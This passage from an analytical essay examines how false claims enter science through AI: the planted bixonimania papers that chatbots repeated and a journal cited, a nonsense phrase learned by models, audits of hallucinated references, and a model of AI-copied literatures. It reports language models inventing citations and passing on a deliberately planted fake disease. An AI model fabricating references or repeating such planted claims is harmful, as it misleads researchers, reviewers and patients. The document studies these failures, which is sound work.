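The first fake paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared under the names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It described software that could supposedly recognise the condition from photographs of eyelids. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, described a trial in which people sat under a blue lamp for up to 12 hours a day. None of these authors exists, and the lead author's full name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". Their employer, Asteria Horizon University, doesn't exist either, and nor does the city it is supposedly in. The papers contain many other signs of fakery:

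| Sign | Where it appears | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| "this entire paper is made up" | Results of the first paper | To have read that far |
| "Fifty made-up individuals" | Methods of the second paper | To have read that far |
| Money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery" | Funding statements of both papers | To have read that far |
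| Thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise | Acknowledgments of the first paper | To have heard of *Star Trek* |
| A source marked "Fictional Reference" | Reference list of the first paper | To check the references |
| "r-BS design" | Title of the second paper | A suspicious mind |
| The ending "-mania" | Titles of both papers | To know that doctors use it for psychiatric conditions |
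| Blue light with wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres | Abstracts of both papers | To know that this range runs from green to red |
| Skin types Q and Z | Abstract of the second paper | To know that the scale runs from I to VI |

Almost anyone who read either paper in full would have realised that it was a joke. But the open admissions appear only in the body of the papers or at the end, not in the abstracts. The first abstract gives a prevalence of about 1 in 90,000 and an accuracy of 92% for the software. The second reports that blue light significantly increased pigmentation, and calls for more research. Someone who read only the abstracts would have needed some knowledge of optics or dermatology to see a problem, and a model that summarised them accurately would have produced a convincing account of a rare disease.

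The second paper also cites articles on the "management" and "pathophysiology" of bixonimania, supposedly from dermatology journals. A reader who trusted the reference list would have concluded that other groups were already studying the condition.

### The paper in *Cureus*

Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients at a hospital in Mullana, India, who had periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. Patients with severe circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, and those with mild ones averaged 3.1 hours. They argued that long screen time contributes to the problem, possibly by straining the muscles around the eyes. They then wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that further research on the mechanism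 was under way, citing the second fake paper.

Banchhor and colleagues added the part about research. The fake paper had only called for further research, so their citation made the claim slightly more impressive. Greenberg found the same problem on a large scale in the β amyloid literature, where authors changed the meaning of papers when they cited them.

The sentence had no effect on the study's results. Banchhor and colleagues sorted their 250 patients into four types of dark circles, and bixonimania was not among them. The invented symptom also fit the patients poorly, since the fake papers described pink eyelids and the patients' skin was mostly brown or brownish black. But the sentence offered an explanation for a real finding about screen time, which may be why it seemed to belong there.

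The paper remained published for 16 months before Cureus retracted it. In its notice, *Retraction* (2026), the journal cited three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and said the editors had lost confidence in the "accuracy or provenance" of the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. The retraction came eight days before *Nature* published its report, so a journalist's questions seem to have exposed the mistake more than the journal's own checks did.

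Nobody has shown that the authors used AI. Reuther (2026), in the short blog post *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, takes the citation as a sign that some researchers use AI to collect references and never read the papers. Osmanovic Thunström draws a similar conclusion about scientists in general, partly from the growing number of reports of false references. But the retraction notice does not mention AI, and an author could have found the fake paper by typing "blue light" and "periorbital hyperpigmentation" into an ordinary search engine, then read only the abstract. Scientists were citing papers without reading them properly long before chatbots existed.

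The reference doesn't show whether the article's authors found the paper through a chatbot. It gives the right title, authors and web address, whereas a reference invented by a model usually leads nowhere. But a chatbot with a search tool could have supplied it, and so could a search engine. Only the authors' account of how they found the paper, or a record of their searches, would settle this. It is much safer to infer that they didn't read the paper closely, because it describes its participants as "made-up" three times. The reviewers and editors who approved the article evidently didn't look up the paper either.

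### How far the belief spread

The *Cureus* article is the only published paper known to have cited the fake research. Smithsonian magazine refers to "some scientists" who cited it, which is accurate for a paper with three authors but could suggest a larger number. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that other authors also cited it and that reviewers stopped them, but says she cannot know.

No record shows a doctor diagnosing a real patient with bixonimania, or a group of specialists coming to believe in it. In the French experiment described earlier, doctors at least considered a made-up brain disease because their software suggested it. The only evidence that any doctors believed in bixonimania is one sentence in the *Cureus* paper, and its authors may have given that sentence very little thought.

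Accounts of the case sometimes overstate the harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public list of AI incidents. Its entry on the case, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, first says that such misinformation "can harm individuals". Two sentences later it calls the effect of the chatbots' answers "a clear harm", but it names nobody who was harmed. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated, so the entry is itself an AI summary that presents a possibility as a fact.

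The most important claim for a research community is that the error spread from the web to chatbots and a journal, and then from the journal back to chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the *Cureus* paper made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. This is plausible, since a model that searches the web may well give a journal more weight than a blog. But proving it would require comparing the same model's answers with and without the paper, and companies were replacing their models throughout this period. The spread from the web is well documented, but the evidence for the last step is her observation.

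Even if she is right, the process stopped well short of a false consensus. Nobody published a second study of bixonimania, and no review repeated the claim. A newcomer who searched the literature in 2025 would have found two fake papers and one sentence in a real one. That might have convinced a student in a hurry, but it was too little to convince a whole field.

### Should researchers plant false papers?

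To limit the harm, the team made the condition mild and rare, and Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients beforehand. She argues that the method works for people with worse intentions, who would not fill their papers with jokes. A prominent warning at the top of each paper would have defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to find out whether people or machines would detect the fakery unaided.

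But the people who asked chatbots about their eyes had not agreed to take part. According to the first fake paper, most patients recover within two weeks if they wear blue-light glasses, and doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis. Someone with an eye infection who received this advice might have bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor. No such case is known, but that is weak reassurance because chatbot users do not normally report what they did next.

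Reuther raises the question of whether the team should have left the papers online. The timing strengthens the objection, because chatbots were already repeating the claim in April 2024. The team therefore had its main answer before it posted the second paper, the one that ended up in a journal, on 6 May. In the team's defence, Osmanovic Thunström also wanted to learn whether models would take preprints seriously, which she had not expected them to do. That would justify posting the papers for a few weeks, but they stayed up for almost two years. The withdrawal notices that now replace *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* and *Bixonimania* describe the content of both as "fabricated and non-authentic".

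Banchhor and colleagues were also harmed. They made a careless mistake, but they lost a paper based on 250 real patients, partly over a source that other researchers had written to deceive. Whether that is unfair depends on how responsible authors are for reading what they cite. Most scientists would probably hold authors largely responsible in principle, though they probably don't always meet that standard themselves.

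### A phrase that nobody planted

"Vegetative electron microscopy" began by accident, so it raises no such ethical problem. The phrase sounds like a laboratory technique but has no meaning. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The articles were printed in two columns, and the software that digitised them read straight across the gap, joining "vegetative" on the left to "electron" on the right.

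Decades later the phrase appeared in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a separate accident, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original articles to continue. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 did so consistently. Two much later models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, still produced it. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about each model's training text and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. Osmanovic Thunström had this route in mind for bixonimania, but the evidence for it is better here because the models continued the passages from what they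 had learned in training.

The test does not show that models put the phrase into the 22 papers. A model that completes a passage from the 1950s with a nonsense term might never use the term when asked to describe an experiment. The two Iranian papers also predate GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so that model cannot have introduced the phrase there. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes another possible source, paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake research and sell authorship. One of the papers, published in 2022, matched an advertisement for authorship on Telegram. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for scientific fraud, suspects that an AI model produced the phrase and that a network of fraudsters then copied it from paper to paper. Translation errors, copying and AI may each explain some of the cases.

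Publishers responded to the phrase in different ways. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, and MDPI corrected another to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a paper from February 2024. Its spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief had confirmed the phrase was shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the material was cellulose made by bacteria from date syrup, not a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

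Nobody defended bixonimania in this way. The editor had apparently never seen the phrase used as a technical term, but he worked out what it could mean instead of concluding that it was a mistake. Scientists often have to do this with unfamiliar terms from neighbouring fields, and they are usually right to assume that the author meant something sensible, but they make the same assumption about errors that have reached print.

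Removing the phrase from the models would be difficult, because deleting every page that contains it from the training text would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. Checking papers for the phrase is easier once someone knows to look for it. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches 130 million articles a week for signs of fraud or misused AI, now flags it. The program can do so only because a Russian chemist, writing under a pseudonym, noticed the odd wording in a paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published work.

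## References to papers that do not exist

A *non-existent reference* cites a work that nobody wrote. It is easier to find than a nonsense phrase because a program can look up every title in a reference list. Nature's *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature* (2026) describes one that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found credited to him. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, did not lead to the preprint.

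Language models often invent references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, most of them small or now outdated, for references in four fields. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 56.8% of the references matched no paper in any of three databases. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classics. Another model then searched the web for 75 of the unmatched references and found that 8 were real, so the true rates of invented references are probably a little lower. When at least three models suggested the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time, so agreement between models was more informative here than in the experiments on shared errors.

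These figures describe what models write when someone asks them for references. How many of the nonexistent papers end up cited in the literature depends on what authors, reviewers and editors check.

### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. They came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central (PMC), a free collection of biomedical articles, from which the team took a random 10% of recent papers. The *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes how they looked for each cited work:

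1. They set aside references without a title (18% of the total) and searched for the others in an index of two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They accepted small differences, such as three wrong characters or a missing subtitle. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed news articles, policy documents and other non-academic sources from the remainder, and corrected titles that software had misread. After a second search, 1.54% of references were still unmatched.
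3. They looked for these in Google Scholar. They treated a work as real if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself, listed the work with at least three citations, or found its exact title in at least three records.

Some real papers fail all three steps because they are obscure or because software garbled the title. This happened at a fairly steady rate before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when language models could hardly have been responsible. Zhao and colleagues therefore never label a single reference as hallucinated. They count only the rise since then:

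hallucinated references in a month = all references that month × (unmatched rate that month − unmatched rate in November 2022)

They compared references to the same journals and other venues over time, so that a shift towards poorly indexed venues would not be mistaken for hallucination. On arXiv the rise was 0.39 percentage points by August 2025. Multiplying that by the roughly 860,000 references that month gives the 3,353 in the table.

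| Archive | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in share of papers with half or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PMC | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

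Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these four collections for the whole of 2025. Their data end in August, so they projected the last four months from a curve fitted to the earlier figures. PMC accounts for almost two thirds of the August total, evidently after they scaled up the 10% sample. Most of the estimated references are therefore in peer-reviewed journals, not in preprints.

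The last two columns show that the unmatched references are spread thinly across papers. The share of papers with mostly unmatched references barely changed, except on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and law. It should have risen sharply if a few fraudsters had generated whole papers. Far more often, an otherwise ordinary paper had gained one or two bad references, as one would expect if authors take a list of suggestions from a model and check only some of them.

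The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect but fairly strong. Subfields of arXiv with more AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers that showed more signs of AI assistance. Newcomers seem most at risk. On arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, just as the doctors with little neuroradiology training were less likely to question neurocadmiumatosis.

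### What moderators and journals let through

Moderators screen preprints for suitability before they appear on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, also had data on 30,981 submissions that moderators had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025 the hallucination rate was 2.2% in rejected manuscripts, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped the rest by rejecting papers that were poor in other ways.

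Journals have more time and more reviewers, but they don't seem to do much better. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with at least one unmatched reference to published versions in PMC. They estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references in these preprints remained after publication. The estimate covers only accepted papers, so if journals rejected the worst manuscripts, peer review stopped more than the remaining 15%.

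A journal's prestige offers only limited protection against references to nonexistent papers. In PMC, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates of these references and the least influential tenth had higher ones, but among the rest the rate fluctuated between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend.

The survey in *GhostCite* suggests why so many fake references get through review. Of 30 reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Among all respondents, 91.5% said that authors are mainly responsible for accurate citations, but 41.5% admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries into their own papers without checking them.

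### Two other counts

A day before Zhao and colleagues posted their preprint in May 2026, *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues about much the same collection of biomedical articles. Topaz had a personal reason to study the problem, which 林 (2026) reports in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese newspaper interview. Topaz had asked a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that models hallucinate, had checked all the references. A journal editor then queried a reference to a paper that did not exist, which the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed.

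CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how a team searched for fabricated references. Many references in PMC include a PubMed identifier, a number that links to one paper's record. The team's software compared each of these references with the linked record. It filtered out harmless mismatches and searched four databases for the titles of the remaining mismatched references. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained its title.

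Among 97.1 million references from January 2023 to February 2026, the team found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In the worst case that CIDRAP describes, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Each fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which is consistent with the larger audit, where they were also spread thinly across papers.

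Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many hallucinated references in PMC for August 2025 alone as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the Lancet audit's reliance on PubMed identifiers. An invented paper has no such identifier, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit excluded references without identifiers. There were about 28 million of these, and invented papers are presumably most common among them. The Lancet letter is best read as a minimum count and as evidence of a trend.

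Both teams place the sharpest rise in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days between a paper's submission and publication. This delay cannot be the whole explanation, because preprints skip most of it and their rates rose at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants, which compile references automatically, came into use around then.

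In the Lancet audit, review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews also cite more works, so a reference in a review may be no more likely to be fake than one in another paper. Still, a scientist who relies on a review would encounter more fabricated references, and Greenberg's study showed how much authority a few reviews can have.

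The third count comes from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference on AI. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 of its accepted papers and had people check what the software flagged. They confirmed 100 probable hallucinations in 53 papers, each of which three to five reviewers had read. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 by their main fault:

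| Main fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | A paper on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Identifier of a different paper | 4 | A working link that leads to another title by other people |
| Unfilled template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
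| Plausible title only | 1 | A title that would suit a known researcher but does not exist |

Ansari coded the references alone, and the boundaries between the types are blurred. The unfilled templates suggest most strongly that nobody checked the entries, since anyone who glanced at them would have seen the problem. A working link to the wrong paper is much harder to catch, because a reviewer who clicks on it sees a real article.

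The 53 papers are about 1% of those scanned, but this figure has no baseline. *GhostCite* checked flagged references by hand at eight computer science conferences, including NeurIPS, and found invalid ones in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, rising to 1.61% in 2025. Many of the earlier papers predate ChatGPT, which shows that human authors also cite papers nobody can find. These percentages are not directly comparable with GPTZero's because they include real papers cited under wrong titles.

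### When the detector makes the error

In January 2026 Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers about language models led to no existing paper. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), withdraws the figure and puts the true rate at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

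Almost all of the first result came from errors in extracting references from PDF files. When the software lost the space after a DOI, it took the next words as part of the identifier, which then failed to work and looked invented. Fragments of tables and captions looked like references to missing papers. None of the 939 citations that the software had flagged was fabricated. İlter's second audit automatically confirmed 652 of them as real works, and 208 did not correspond to any reference. The software had extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated citations.

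Most of the 13 were what İlter calls *chimeric references*, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. For example, one survey cites "ContrastiveMix" as a paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix paper is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about searching for documents across languages. Two chimeric references had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so checking the identifier would seem to confirm them.

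False alarms matter so much because fabrications are rare. Suppose that 1,400 of a million references are fabricated (İlter's rate) and that a detector finds all of them but also flags 1% of the real ones. It will flag almost 10,000 real references, and only about 12% of its alarms will be correct. *GhostCite* reports this problem even with fairly strict matching. Its software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations, and after a month's work 16 people had confirmed only 739 as invalid. The rest were real papers or non-academic sources such as websites.

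The same problem affects each of the main estimates differently:

| Estimate | Effect of false alarms | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: 146,932 references in 2025 | A constant rate cancels out, but a rising one would inflate the estimate | Invented works that at least three records mention |
| Topaz and colleagues: 4,046 references | The system was right about 91% of the time, so around 360 may be real | References without a PubMed identifier |
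| GPTZero: 100 references at NeurIPS | Probably few, because people checked each one, but some may be human errors | Anything the software did not flag |
| İlter: 13 of 9,012 references | Probably few, though İlter alone reviewed the verdicts | Inventions close enough to a real title to match it |

İlter's criticism applies least to the trend that Zhao and colleagues found. They read references from PDFs for the 39% of arXiv papers without source files, but that process also caused errors before 2023, so subtracting the earlier rate removes them. The rise also appears in bioRxiv and PMC, whose references come as structured data. Something else since 2022, such as more citations to obscure work, may still have made real references harder to match. On arXiv, an increase of 0.1 percentage points from such causes would account for a quarter of the estimate.

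İlter's rate is less than half the rate Zhao and colleagues give for arXiv, although the surveys he checked come from computer science, where Zhao's team found more hallucination than in most fields. The difference may be partly luck. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references İlter found were in two papers, so a different choice of 50 surveys could easily have given a much higher or lower rate.

Language models are not yet a proven way to judge references. *GhostCite* reports that 13 models with web search averaged 38% accuracy when classifying references as valid or invalid, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those models are no longer current. A more lasting problem, which *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) points out, is that many commercial checkers return only "real" or "fake". İlter argues that a tool should distinguish between a work it could not find and one it could not check.

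### From one reference list to the next

A reference to a paper that does not exist can get its own entry in Google Scholar. Google Scholar includes works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, which it marks "[citation]". Once a published paper cites an invented work, a search for the title may turn up such an entry, and a careful author who checks the reference may conclude that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found that entries of this kind have multiplied since 2024. In their audit, they counted a work as real only if it had three mentions in Google Scholar, so that a single mistaken citation would not be enough. But an invented reference that authors have copied into enough papers would pass this test, so the audit will tend to miss the inventions that have spread furthest.

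Authors copy references. *GhostCite* traces a wrong title for a well-known machine learning paper, "AugMix", through 16 papers at three conferences. Google Scholar listed 220 citations under that title. The error apparently came from the "cite" button on a website for conference papers, so language models may not have been involved. The paper exists, and anyone who found it would have seen the right title.

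The evidence is thinner for works that don't exist. Ansari found one of the NeurIPS hallucinations, a supposed 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d", in the first version of another group's preprint. That group later corrected the reference. Ansari suggests that a model learned it from the preprint during training and repeated it. The NeurIPS author could also have copied it directly, or used a chatbot that found the preprint by searching. In each case, the invented reference remained in use after the preprint was corrected, but nobody has shown that it changed either paper's claims.

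The most serious reports concern medicine. Topaz told ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026) that some of the 18 fake references in one paper "are already being cited by other papers and appear in systematic reviews". A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, and doctors' guidelines often depend on such reviews. In the Chinese interview, Topaz instead says that other authors keep citing the papers that contain fake references. Neither account identifies a review or a conclusion that would change without the fake reference. İlter calls it an open question whether authors copy chimeric references, and suggests tracing them by their odd combinations of title, authors and identifier. The known case of a false claim passing from a fake source into a journal is still bixonimania, where the fake papers existed and could be read.

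A reference to a paper that does not exist shows that the writer did not read the source, but not that anyone holds a false belief. A heart specialist may write a true sentence about a familiar drug and ask a chatbot for a citation. If the chatbot invents one, the sentence is still true, and colleagues who know the field will believe it for other reasons. The risk of a false belief is greater when the chatbot also wrote the sentence, or when a newcomer accepts the sentence because it has a citation. The audits cannot distinguish these cases because they look up titles and do not assess the sentences that cite them.

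We also learn little from nonexistent references about the real papers that authors cite without reading. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for something it does not claim is more common than citing a nonexistent one, and much harder to detect. They found that papers with hallucinated references tended to draw their genuine references from more productive and more cited authors than comparable papers did, so a model may have suggested many of those references too.

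### Bans and corrections

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions clearly contain unchecked AI output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that "incontrovertible evidence" of such output "means we can't trust anything in the paper", as 404 Media reported. Hallucinated references count as evidence, and so do leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise the summary. A non-existent reference can show that the authors failed to check the output, and the penalty is for that failure, whether or not the paper's claims are false.

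Dietterich's threshold protects authors from faulty detectors. A ban based on the software behind İlter's first version would have punished people for spaces missing from PDF files. But the threshold also slows enforcement, because someone must confirm each case. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that experts on research integrity support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

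Publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Lancet audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the letter's authors works. Some of the papers were only weeks old, but the audit went back to 2023. Topaz and Ansari both want publishers and conferences to check references automatically when authors submit a paper, which would let honest authors fix mistakes before anyone reads them. In the *GhostCite* survey, 70% of respondents strongly supported such checks and 3% opposed them.

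The two large audits cannot show whether penalties work, because their data end in August 2025 and February 2026. A fair test would compare the change on arXiv after the ban with the change over the same period on an archive that has no such rule, since better AI tools may reduce invented references everywhere. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". If the headline proves right, editors will lose one of their clearest signs that an author has pasted in text without checking it.

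## A model of a literature written and summarised by the same AI

A few bad papers do little harm to a summary if most of the others get the answer right. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) calculates how many papers can copy an AI's mistake before the same AI repeats it in its summary. The result is mathematical and depends on the paper's assumptions, so it does not show how close any real field is to the limit.

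### How much copying a literature can absorb

Suppose that a large number of papers address one yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Careful papers report original research, and each gives the right answer with probability *q*, which is more than a half. The remaining papers, a share *s* of the total, repeat one AI's answer without any independent work. A reader asks for a summary, which reports the answer that most of the papers give.

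When the AI is right, the copied papers just add to the correct majority. When it is wrong, only careful papers can be right, and the correct ones make up this share of the literature:

(1 − *s*) × *q*

The summary is right only if this share is more than a half, which means that

*s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*)

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the limit is 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%. For 1,000 papers on a question that the AI gets wrong, the count looks like this:

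| Copied papers | Papers with the right answer | Papers with the wrong answer | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 560 | 440 | Right |
| 375 | 500 | 500 | Tied, which Kuhle counts as an error |
| 400 | 480 | 520 | Wrong |

The limit is well below half because some careful papers are also wrong, and on a yes-or-no question they give the same wrong answer as the AI. In a field where careful papers are right only 60% of the time, the limit is 16.7%.

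In a very large literature, the summary is never wrong below the limit, but above it the summary is wrong as often as the AI. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the summary's error rate jumps from zero to 5% at the limit. That is still better than the 20% error rate of a single careful paper, so a reader could reasonably keep using the summary. But everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes, so they won't find them by comparing their conclusions.

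Copied papers can pass the limit even if no more authors start copying. In Kuhle's model, authors write more papers when each one costs them less. Careful authors bear the costs of research and writing, while copiers bear only the cost of writing, and AI lowers only that cost. Suppose a fifth of authors copy. If writing a paper costs as much as the research behind it, each copier writes twice as many papers as a careful author, and copiers produce 33% of the literature. If writing costs a quarter as much as the research, each copier writes five times as many, and copiers produce 56%.

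### AI referees

Kuhle then supposes that journals leave peer review to the same AI, and that the summary covers only the papers it accepts. The AI accepts every paper that agrees with it, but only a fraction *r* of those that disagree. When it is wrong, the papers that disagree are the correct ones, so the limit falls:

*s* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*))

If careful papers are right 80% of the time and the AI accepts half of the papers that disagree with it, the summary becomes wrong once more than 16.7% of submitted papers copy the AI's wrong answer. Without review, the limit would be 37.5%. Suppose 200 of 1,000 submitted papers copy the wrong answer. Of the 800 careful papers, 640 are right and 160 are wrong, so without review the right papers would outnumber the wrong ones by 640 to 360. But the AI accepts all 360 wrong papers and only 320 of the right ones, so the summary is wrong.

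If the AI accepts fewer than a quarter of the papers that disagree with it, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even if nobody copies. Of 1,000 careful papers, 200 would be wrong and would all be accepted, while fewer than 200 of the 800 correct papers would be.

Kuhle assumes that the AI is as likely to accept a dissenting paper that is wrong as one that is right. An AI referee that good evidence could persuade would do much less damage, even if it rejected almost every false objection to its correct answers, as long as it accepted most of the papers that exposed its mistakes. Kuhle doesn't estimate how often real AI referees accept such papers.

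The simplest remedy in the model is to base the summary on a preprint server without referees, which restores the limit of 37.5%. Journals could still review papers for human readers. But preprint servers have begun to filter too. In October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, arXiv began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere before being posted. Kuhle points out that under such a rule, referees also filter what appears on the server.

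### Giving copied papers less weight

A summary could also give copied papers less weight than careful ones. Suppose 60% of 1,000 papers copy a wrong answer. Of the 400 careful papers, 320 are right and 80 are wrong, a margin of 240. The right answer wins only if the 600 copied papers together count for less than that margin, so each must have less than 0.4 of a careful paper's weight. If 90% of the papers were copied, each would need less than about 0.07.

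To apply these weights, the AI needs information about where each paper came from. It has to identify the papers that share its own errors, but it judges those papers to be correct.

The amount of AI-generated text in a paper would be a poor guide to Kuhle's share *s*, which covers only papers that adopt the AI's answer without independent work. A careful author who uses a chatbot to polish the English still contributes an independent result. Some authors may also follow the AI on one question and work independently on another. If the copying authors adopt the AI's answer only half the time, the limit doubles to 75%.

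### Why readers check less when writing is cheap

Readers would not depend on a majority vote if they checked every paper. Kuhle explains why they check a shrinking share of papers when writing one becomes easier than reading one.

Each reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or check it and use it only if it is right. Using a correct result brings a gain *V*, and using a wrong one causes damage *D*. An author's reputation, *ρ*, is the chance that a paper by that author is right. If checking costs *c*, the average payoffs are:

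- ignore: 0
- trust: *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D*
- check: *ρV* − *c*

Checking is better than ignoring when *ρ* is above *c*/*V*, and better than trusting when *ρ* is below 1 − *c*/*D*. Readers therefore check authors with middling reputations. With the values from Kuhle's graphs, *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, the range shrinks as follows:

| Cost of checking a paper | Reputations that readers ignore | Reputations that they check | Reputations that they trust |
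|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Below 20% | 20 to 90% | Above 90% |
| 0.4 | Below 40% | 40 to 80% | Above 80% |
| 0.6 | Below 60% | 60 to 70% | Above 70% |
| 0.67 | Below 67% | None | Above 67% |

The more papers there are, the more a field gives up by checking any one of them, because its time for checking is limited and another paper may matter more. If writing took no effort or money, the number of papers would grow without limit while the number that readers checked stayed the same. Readers would then believe or ignore a paper purely because of who wrote it.

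Reputation already affects reviewers. Kuhle cites an experiment in which referees received the same paper but were shown different author names or none. When referees saw only the name of the Nobel laureate co-author, 23% wanted to reject the paper, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the junior co-author's name.

arXiv's recent history shows how quickly the supply of papers can grow. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double, and then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. According to Avasthi (2026), submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years.

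On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Avasthi objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This is only one month of data, but it suggests that a few very prolific submitters were not the main cause of the high volume of submissions.

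These figures illustrate only part of the model. They show that the supply of papers is growing and the staff is strained, but arXiv's moderators never checked whether papers were correct, and nobody has counted how many papers readers check.

The process can also run in reverse, because it depends on the effort of writing a paper relative to the time needed to check one. In one of Kuhle's examples, the effort of writing halves while the checking time falls by three quarters, and readers end up checking everything. AI that made it much easier to rerun an analysis could help unknown authors, since readers would have time to check their papers.

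### How well the assumptions hold

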